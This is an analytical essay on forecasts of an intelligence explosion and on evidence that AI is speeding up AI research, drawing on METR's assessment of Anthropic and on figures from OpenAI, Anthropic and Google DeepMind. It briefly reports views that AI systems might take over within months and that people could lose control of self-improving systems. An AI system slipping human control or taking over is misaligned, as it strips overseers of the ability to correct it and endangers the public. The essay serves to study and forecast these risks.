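*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compared the first nine months of the AI 2027 scenario with what happened. Quantitative measures had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace, and most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. For example, the scenario predicted a top score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the actual top score was 74.5%. OpenAI reached a valuation of $500 billion in October instead of June, while its revenue was slightly higher than predicted, at about $20 billion a year.

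They graded their own predictions, as Kurzweil did, but they published the full list and reported an unflattering result. The figure depends on the averaging method; counting each prediction separately, instead of grouping them by type, gives a mean of 75%. With more data in July 2026, their preliminary estimate for the grouped measure also rose to about 75%.

The scenario began in April 2025 and placed the climb to superintelligence in 2027, 21 to 33 months later. At 75% of that pace, the climb would come after 28 to 44 months, between roughly August 2027 and the end of 2028. These dates assume a constant pace, but a feedback loop would speed progress up, and slower growth in chips and staff would hold it back.

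The scenario's writers have revised their forecasts. In January 2026, Kokotajlo's median for the full automation of coding was 2029. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved it to mid-2028, mainly because coding agents had improved faster than the writers expected. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) made only small changes in August.

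Then METR estimated in November that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because of AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) worked out that AI alone must be speeding progress up by about 1.7 times. Less than three months earlier, even under their most aggressive model, a speedup that large by November had less than a 4% chance. All of them now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development. They define this as AI so good that a company would rather have it and no human researchers than the best human researchers in the world and no AI.

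Their methods give dates from February 2027 to mid-2028. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of the methods extend the same recent trend or start from METR's estimate. That estimate is uncertain, and METR would not have been surprised by a true speedup anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collects other revised forecasts from the same weeks. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano thought AI systems might take over within six to twelve months. Mowshowitz also lists many sceptics.

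### Too early, then too late

| Prediction | Made | Window | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good: an ultraintelligent machine, more likely than not | 1965 | By the end of 2000 | Failed |
| Vinge: the means to create superhuman intelligence | 1993 | By 2023 | Closed, result disputable |
| Vinge: greater-than-human intelligence | 1993 | 2005 to 2030 | Open |
| Kurzweil: human-level AI | 1999 | By 2029 | Open |
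| Kurzweil: the Singularity | 2005 | 2045 | Open |
| *AI 2027*: superintelligence | 2025 | By the end of 2027 | Open, behind schedule |
| Lifland and colleagues: a superhuman AI researcher | November 2026 | During 2027 | Open |

Four of the five predictions still open will reach their deadlines by the end of 2030. If all four fail, the enthusiasts' record will look much worse than it does now, and Kurzweil's 2045 date will be the only famous prediction still open.

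Good's and Kurzweil's predictions support the usual lesson that enthusiasts name dates too soon. Recent forecasts support the opposite lesson, that even well-informed people expect too little progress. The two lessons come from different kinds of prediction. Good was guessing 35 years ahead when a new kind of mind would arrive, and he had no useful trend to extend. The recent forecasters were mostly predicting test scores a few years ahead, and many of them assumed that a fast trend would slow down, a mistake Todd says he also made.

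Forecasters have had to raise their estimates of AI's abilities again and again, which is a good reason to move current forecasts earlier. But the dozens of forecasts that AI has beaten are not independent evidence, because the same few advances in training produced most of the high scores. Forecasters can also underestimate how well AI will do on tests and still overestimate how fast it will change the world. Most expected no large effect on output or employment by now, and Todd notes that they were right.

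Hardly any forecasts about the feedback loop itself have reached their target dates. The clearest miss so far is from a model that predicted too slow a speedup, with a probability of less than 4% for the one METR's estimate implies. This is only one surprise, and it rests on an uncertain estimate for one company. METR's pilot question about a threefold acceleration remains open until 2029.

### The warning of September 2026

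Twenty-two people issued a joint warning on September 28, 2026, in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). They include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Barto, all winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. They also include Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist; Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic; and Dawn Song, a Berkeley professor who also has a senior post at Meta. They wrote in a personal capacity, according to *The window for action may close* (Stan, 2026).

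Another signatory is Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, who co-chaired the sceptical AAAI panel of 2009. Seventeen years later, he endorsed the claim that an intelligence explosion is possible, that preliminary evidence points towards one, and that governments should prepare urgently.

Chan and colleagues' central claim is that if AI systems automate most or all AI research, software progress could compress years of advances into months or less. They write that AI systems are on track to automate most of this research, and possibly all of it, within a few years. Once AI reaches expert level at today's running costs, one leading company would have enough chips to run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers. They add that, according to some tentative extrapolations, by mid-2028 AI will complete research projects that take people months.

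Their most dramatic figure is a tenfold increase in the pace of progress within about a year and a half of full automation. This assumes that the returns parameter stays between 1.2 and 1.9 and that no other bottleneck appears. The bottlenecks they think might appear are too few chips or too little data, tasks that resist automation, and training runs that take months. They call the evidence on computing power mixed and say there is no direct evidence on how much slow processes would matter. They also think AI has not yet raised productivity enough to start an explosion, though newer systems are probably getting close. *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"* (Olson, 2026) first reports them as saying that self-improving AI "will" create one, and only further down that they consider it far from certain.

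The signatures are weaker evidence than a survey in one respect, because nobody knows how many equally distinguished people would have refused to sign. The paper is also not independent of the models of the feedback loop, since Tom Davidson, one of the 22, helped build some of them. Company scientists are also, in a way, promoting their products when they announce that those products may soon outthink everyone. But the paper proposes measures that companies seldom volunteer for, including outside auditors, limits on how much capabilities may increase in a given period, and ways to pause particular research workloads.

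Chan and colleagues name three dangers of an intelligence explosion: that AI's abilities outrun society's capacity to adapt, that people lose control of the systems, and that whoever owns them escapes the usual checks on power. They want governments to prepare defences in advance, because an explosion could happen faster than governments normally make policy. They would start by requiring companies to report figures that are mostly available only internally: how much of their research AI does, how fast their algorithms are improving, and how they divide spending between people, experiments and running AI researchers.

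## Measurements of AI research done by AI

Some of the figures that Chan and colleagues want governments to require are already public. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published estimates of how much research work their AI systems do, Google DeepMind commented on its pace, and Anthropic let an outside evaluator examine internal data. Other researchers have tried to estimate how much more individuals can do with AI.

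People who discuss this evidence often conflate three claims: that researchers get more done with AI than without it, that AI progress has sped up, and that the extra progress makes AI so much better at research that progress speeds up again. An intelligence explosion requires all three, and there is far more evidence for the first than for the last.

Progress can speed up without any help from AI. Epoch AI found that the best score on its capabilities index began to rise 90% faster in April 2024, when AI could do hardly any research by itself. The change roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models, which human researchers developed to work through a problem in writing before answering. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of capability, and reasoning models again seemed to be the cause.

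### Developers who misjudged their own speed

An experiment is the best way to find out whether AI helps, because people normally use it where they expect it to help. METR ran one in early 2025. According to the programmer Simon Willison, METR gave 16 experienced open-source developers tasks from their own projects and allowed AI on some of the tasks, chosen at random. The developers took 19% longer when they could use AI, but believed it had made them about 20% faster.

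The slowdown is out of date because AI systems have improved greatly since then, but the misjudgement still matters. METR (2026) cited the misjudgement, a gap of about 40 percentage points, as a reason to doubt the answers to its later survey on AI and productivity. METR's own staff reported smaller gains than any other group in that survey, perhaps because they remembered the trial.

The trial missed some of the developers' work, and this problem grew as AI improved. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, a participant recalls holding back tasks that felt too important or daunting to risk having to do without AI. Large, open-ended projects also stayed out because they were hard to specify. When METR (2026) collected new data, it concluded that it was systematically missing the tasks on which developers expected AI to help most, and probably the keenest users as well,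 so its new estimate was likely too low. It had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may have put some people off. Developers who refuse to work without AI presumably find it useful, but their refusal doesn't measure how much faster it makes them.

Estimates of how much AI speeds up AI research rely heavily on self-reports. According to Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Anthropic's staff reported in March 2026 that AI had made them about four times as productive, and informal reports had reached about 12 times by November. These numbers are ambiguous. Someone might answer "four" because they write code four times as fast, because they get four times as much research done, or because they think the whole company is moving four times as fast. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* therefore recommends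 surveying employees who clearly understand these distinctions, even if they are not a representative sample.

### Eight times the code

Code is easier to count. The post Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that contributors at the company merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. But researchers also read, think, argue and wait for experiments. Suppose half of research time goes on coding, coding becomes eight times faster, and nothing else changes. Work that used to take one day now takes 0.5 + 0.5/8 = 0.5625 days, so the whole speeds up by

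1 / (0.5 + 0.5/8) ≈ 1.8 times.

Even if coding took no time at all, research would go only twice as fast.

Thomas Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, pointed out that this simple calculation can't fully describe Anthropic. If every project needed code and other work in fixed proportions, the amount of code could at most double, however fast people wrote it. An eightfold rise means researchers now write more code for each project. Some of the extra code is useful, since a researcher can test ten versions of an idea instead of thinking hard about which one to test.

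Kwa therefore used a formula in which extra code can partly replace other work. If the amount of code grows by a factor of M and researchers used to spend a share β of their time coding, research output grows by a factor of M^β. For an eightfold increase in code and half of the time spent coding, the factor is 8^0.5, or about 2.8. This result hardly changes if code is a somewhat better or worse replacement for other work, but it changes more if the extra code is worth less than the old code.

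| Assumption | Increase in each researcher's output |
|---|---|
| Fixed proportions, with coding eight times faster | 1.8 times |
| Code can partly replace other work, and all code is equally valuable | 2.8 times |
| The same, but AI speeds up unimportant code more than important code | 2.3 to 2.7 times |
| The same again, and AI uses 1.83 times as many lines for the same job | 1.8 to 2.1 times |

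The figure of 1.83 comes from METR's 2025 trial and is very uncertain. Kwa's central estimate was about 2.5, assuming that AI helps only with code, though others at METR disagree with the analysis. One weak point is its assumption that researchers spend their time sensibly. Kwa's colleagues had used AI to produce a lot of code they would not have written by hand, such as a diagram of all the dependencies in a project. Researchers may also spend too much time directing AI because it can be more fun than the rest of their job.

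A commenter on the LessWrong version of Kwa's post described a similar experience in product development. The commenter's team could test more ideas at lower cost but found good ones about as often as before.

Research also depends on computing power, so its pace rises less than researchers' productivity does if they have no additional chips. Kwa used a rough rule from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which the pace of research rises with labour to the power of 0.55 and with computing power to the power of 0.45. By that rule, if researchers get 2.8 times as much done with the same chips, research moves about 1.8 times as fast. To double the pace, they would need to get 3.5 times as much done.

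All the estimates in the table assume that coding used to take half of researchers' time, and Kwa is quite unsure of that share. If it took only a quarter, eight times the code would mean 1.7 times the output instead of 2.8. If it did take half, but AI also made the rest of the work 1.3 times as productive, the 2.8 would rise to 3.2.

### Tasks that agents finish

Counting finished tasks avoids some of these problems. OpenAI had aimed to build an "automated research intern" by September 2026, meaning a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. That month, *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had reached this goal. In mid-August, AI agents in OpenAI's research organisation ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. Until June, the agents' total running time had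 been shorter than the humans' working time.

The company published a second report, also called *Research acceleration* (2026), on November 18. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), agents in October completed an estimated 46% of delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours without human intervention, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%.

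The agents had probably improved, but researchers had also changed what they delegated, and OpenAI's figures don't separate the two effects. For example, if half of the tasks delegated in March were easy ones with a 40% success rate and half were hard ones with a 6% success rate, the average would be 23%. If researchers then learned to delegate only the easy ones, the average would rise to 40% without any improvement in the agents.

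Success also depends heavily on the kind of task. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed at 75% of those that involved writing code to serve finished models. A plausible reason is that a training run produces a steady stream of numbers in which an agent can spot problems. Code that serves models must be fast as well as correct, and it must work with large systems that the agent may not fully understand.

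This uneven ability limits how much an agent can do alone. If a project needed one task of each kind and the results were independent, an agent would finish both in about 20% of cases. OpenAI warned in its September report that a failure at any step can delay the whole process and that the tasks hardest to automate will take up a growing share of researchers' effort. In the six months the report covered, over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. Agents used very little of their output for high-level planning.

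In a survey of 101 people at OpenAI, the median respondent would give up 40% of their team's staff in exchange for three months of access to the best agents. If six people with agents do as much work as ten without them, each person gets about 1.7 times as much done. That is much less than the 12-fold gain Anthropic's staff reported informally. Even 1.7 may be too high, because a team that loses 40% of its members can drop its least useful projects.

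Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes a set of public measures, including the share of the company's research and development that its AI, Claude, leads. Claude leads a task if it completes most of the work from a broad instruction while a person supervises. The Rundown AI reports that this share, weighted by how long the tasks would take people, rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. If those tasks no longer took any human time and the rest took as long as before, research would go 1/0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast. A larger speed-up would have to come from AI helping with the work that people still lead.

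For its September figures, OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had succeeded. Anthropic relied partly on ratings by Claude. Both companies' figures could therefore be too high if AI systems overrate AI work.

### Choosing what to try

According to The Rundown AI, people whom OpenAI interviewed still criticised their agents' research judgement and complained about "AI slop". Judgement matters a lot for the feedback loop because experiments use scarce chips, and even a thousand agents would mostly waste those chips if they picked bad experiments.

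Suppose a company has enough chips for 100 experiments a month, and one experiment in twenty leads to an improvement. If the chips are already fully used, an agent that instantly writes the code for every experiment leaves the company with the same five improvements a month. An agent that chooses better experiments, so that one in ten succeeds, doubles the number to ten.

In the spring, AI seemed to help much more with writing code than with choosing experiments. Kwa notes that Anthropic, in the report it published with its Mythos model in April, said the acceleration was mainly in engineering, not in research judgement.

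AI agents may be starting to contribute research ideas. Interviewees at OpenAI credited people with the ideas they were asked about behind GPT-6 Astra, but said that Codex, the company's coding agent, had helped generate key insights for training GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" of keeping an edge over AI in ideas. If agents become good at choosing experiments, a shortage of chips will slow the use of AI to improve AI less than many sceptics expect.

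The companies' figures support the claim that AI helps research and suggest that it is helping more over time, but none of them measures whether AI progress has become faster.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most direct study of the pace of progress is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic invited METR to do the study, according to Altoona Mirror's *Research group* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from August 12 to October 29. They held about fifteen interviews and examined data on test scores, training computation, staff numbers and AI use.

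Researchers compared how fast scores on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index rose between March 2024 and October 2025 with how fast they had risen since.

| Analysis | Recent pace compared with the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Other ways of analysing the scores | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
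| Range that would not surprise METR | About 1.3 to 3 times |

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks. The index consists of tests with clear answers, and METR is unsure how far the result applies to messier work. Anthropic's models are also getting close to full marks on many of the tests. One explanation METR considers for the lower figure of 1.4 is that Anthropic tunes its models less closely to such tests than other developers do.

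Evidence from unreleased models rules out a single jump with the Mythos model and an otherwise unchanged pace. The public data alone could fit that pattern, as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), so an outsider might have missed the speed-up. The acceleration surprised some well-informed people, including Greenblatt, who had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

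A deeper problem with saying "twice as fast" is that the index's units are arbitrary. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no existing measure of AI capability avoids this problem. If points at the top of the index are easier to gain than points lower down, steady progress would look like acceleration. If they are harder to gain, METR's estimate is too low. The measurement still has some value because the index had risen fairly steadily before, but the arbitrary units are a reason not to take the factor of two too literally.

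The cause of the speedup is harder to establish. METR is confident that training computation did not grow faster and so did not cause the change. It guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%, while other factors probably played a part in late 2025. The estimate does not come from a controlled experiment, and nobody can observe what Anthropic would have achieved without AI. METR also reports that AI alone can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, though researchers had seen "signs of life".

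Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not public, and it removed a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying the information could speed up other developers. The redacted material includes estimates of how fast algorithms are improving and details of bottlenecks. Readers can therefore check the steeper line on the index, at least in outline, but have to trust METR about its cause. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

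Mythos, announced in the spring, was an unusually large improvement, and Anthropic attributed the gains it could identify to human research rather than AI. According to *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, the company considered its interviews with the people involved its most direct evidence, but admitted they were also the evidence it could least substantiate in public. By the autumn, METR thought that most of the acceleration came from AI. Outsiders can't verify either judgement, though both could be right because they concern different months.

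### How much help a doubling requires

If AI has nearly doubled the pace of progress, it must have made researchers far more than twice as productive. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, explains why in three steps.

First, AI progress comes from both better software and more training computation. If the two normally contribute equally and computation keeps growing at its old rate, software has to improve three times as fast to double the overall rate of progress. Cotra uses a range of two to three times to allow for uncertainty.

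Second, researchers need chips as well as labour to improve software. If both matter equally and the number of chips stays fixed, the pace of progress rises only with the square root of labour. Speeding up software progress by a factor of two to three therefore takes four to nine times as much labour.

Third, faster progress uses up the easy improvements sooner, so after several months the same pace takes even more labour. Cotra's rough guess for the current figure is ten times.

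That is close to the informal 12-fold reports from Anthropic's staff but far from Kwa's estimate for the spring. By Cotra's reasoning, researchers who got 2.8 times as much done would have raised the overall pace by only about a third. AI may have become much more helpful between the spring and October, and it may help a great deal with work other than code. The true acceleration may also be nearer the bottom of METR's range than the middle. The productivity figures aren't good enough to decide between these explanations.

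### Anthropic's threshold

The factor of two also has a formal meaning. Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". In the version that took effect in July 2026, as Cotra summarises it, Anthropic meets the threshold if two conditions hold:

- The company observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research.
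- AI is plausibly the cause, as opposed to faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

Anthropic's statements have gradually moved closer to reporting a doubling. In April it described the acceleration as well short of a sustained doubling due to AI. Its public report in August acknowledged a large speed-up but put it below a doubling. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes an unpublished version of the same report in which Anthropic was less definite. The central estimate there was just under two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the unpublished report's indicators, which is so close to two that "less than two" is accurate but not very informative.

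METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its mid-July models were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR (2026) had been more critical of the previous report, from February, and did not think it adequately supported its conclusion. METR criticised a staff survey's small sample and framing, and objected that the argument overlooked the possibility of a large acceleration before AI fully automates research. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that much of the supporting evidence was not public.

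In early November, Anthropic warned in the filing for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra thought METR's report showed that Anthropic already had. On November 10, Anthropic announced in an amended filing that it had met the threshold, but said it based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. The announcement is therefore partly a forecast, and citing it as a second measurement alongside METR's would be a mistake.

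### Google DeepMind's steady pace

Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in October. AI wrote most of its production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). The company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, although Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

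This is the clearest case of AI helping research without any visible acceleration. AI might merely have saved people some typing, or it might have helped a lot, but only enough to offset improvements getting harder to find. Google's figures are consistent with both explanations.

About a month later, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the company's recent gains, in an interview described in The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The remark fits poorly with the October report. Perhaps things changed quickly, since the company released several models that autumn, or perhaps Kavukcuoglu meant only that AI now helps build AI. I give the October report more weight because it included figures and played down the company's own technology.

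### Interests and secrecy

AI companies have motives both to overstate and to understate these figures. Anthropic published most of its figures in the months around its stock market listing, when investors might welcome news that its research was speeding up. A company whose safety policy has a threshold at two also has a reason to report a number just below two. The leaders of these companies have also been asking for limits on the whole industry, and fast progress makes their case more urgent. OpenAI released its September figures while its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, was calling for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*).

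METR is more independent but depends on the companies for access. It took no payment for the Anthropic assessment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models, and it lists several other AI companies that have provided access. During the project, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between safety and capabilities. One member of METR's team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed that person's work. METR disclosed all this and acknowledged that it could lose access in future if it criticised redactions.

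Other companies could in principle publish comparable data. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), responded to a chart from Pachocki with one of the company's own. Both charts show pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Kaplan points out that companies rarely share such data. Pretraining loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems, so a company could make rapid progress that the measure hardly shows.

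### Whether the speed-up feeds itself

METR's estimate compares only two periods, so it can show that progress sped up, but not whether the cause was a large, one-off gain from better coding agents or the beginning of an intelligence explosion. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR saw no clear obstacle to progress speeding up still more in the coming year. That removes one reason to expect the process to stall, but Anthropic redacted the details.

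Cotra's third step suggests a better test, because it means that AI help has to keep growing just to maintain the new pace. Suppose research effort used to double every year, and software now has to improve three times as fast as before. Effort then has to double three times a year, or grow eightfold. If hiring and new chips still provide one of those doublings, AI help has to quadruple every year to provide the other two. AI help has to grow even faster for progress to keep speeding up.

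Taken at face value, the reports from Anthropic's staff show AI help tripling from about four to about twelve in seven or eight months, which is more than a fourfold increase a year. Code per person rose from 2.5 times the old level in late 2025 to eight times in the spring, though research output rose by much less. These numbers are compatible with a self-sustaining loop. But they come from an informal survey and a count of lines of code, and METR's trial showed that people can badly misjudge their own productivity. Naam's estimate that the loop is still several times too weak to sustain itself relied on lower figures for AI help, and nobody has settled which figures are right.

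Anthropic wrote in *When AI builds itself* that full recursive self-improvement, in which an AI designs its own successor without people, had not arrived and was not inevitable. The loop of AI improving AI could sustain itself before then, with people still doing part of the work. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities relevant to AI research and development are becoming harder to measure, even in public models.

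METR could learn a lot by repeating its assessment in a year with the same index and harder tests. If Anthropic were still improving its models at about twice the old rate, AI help would have grown only enough to offset the increasing difficulty of the research. A pace of three or four times the old rate, without faster growth in chips or staff, would be strong evidence that the speed-up was feeding itself.
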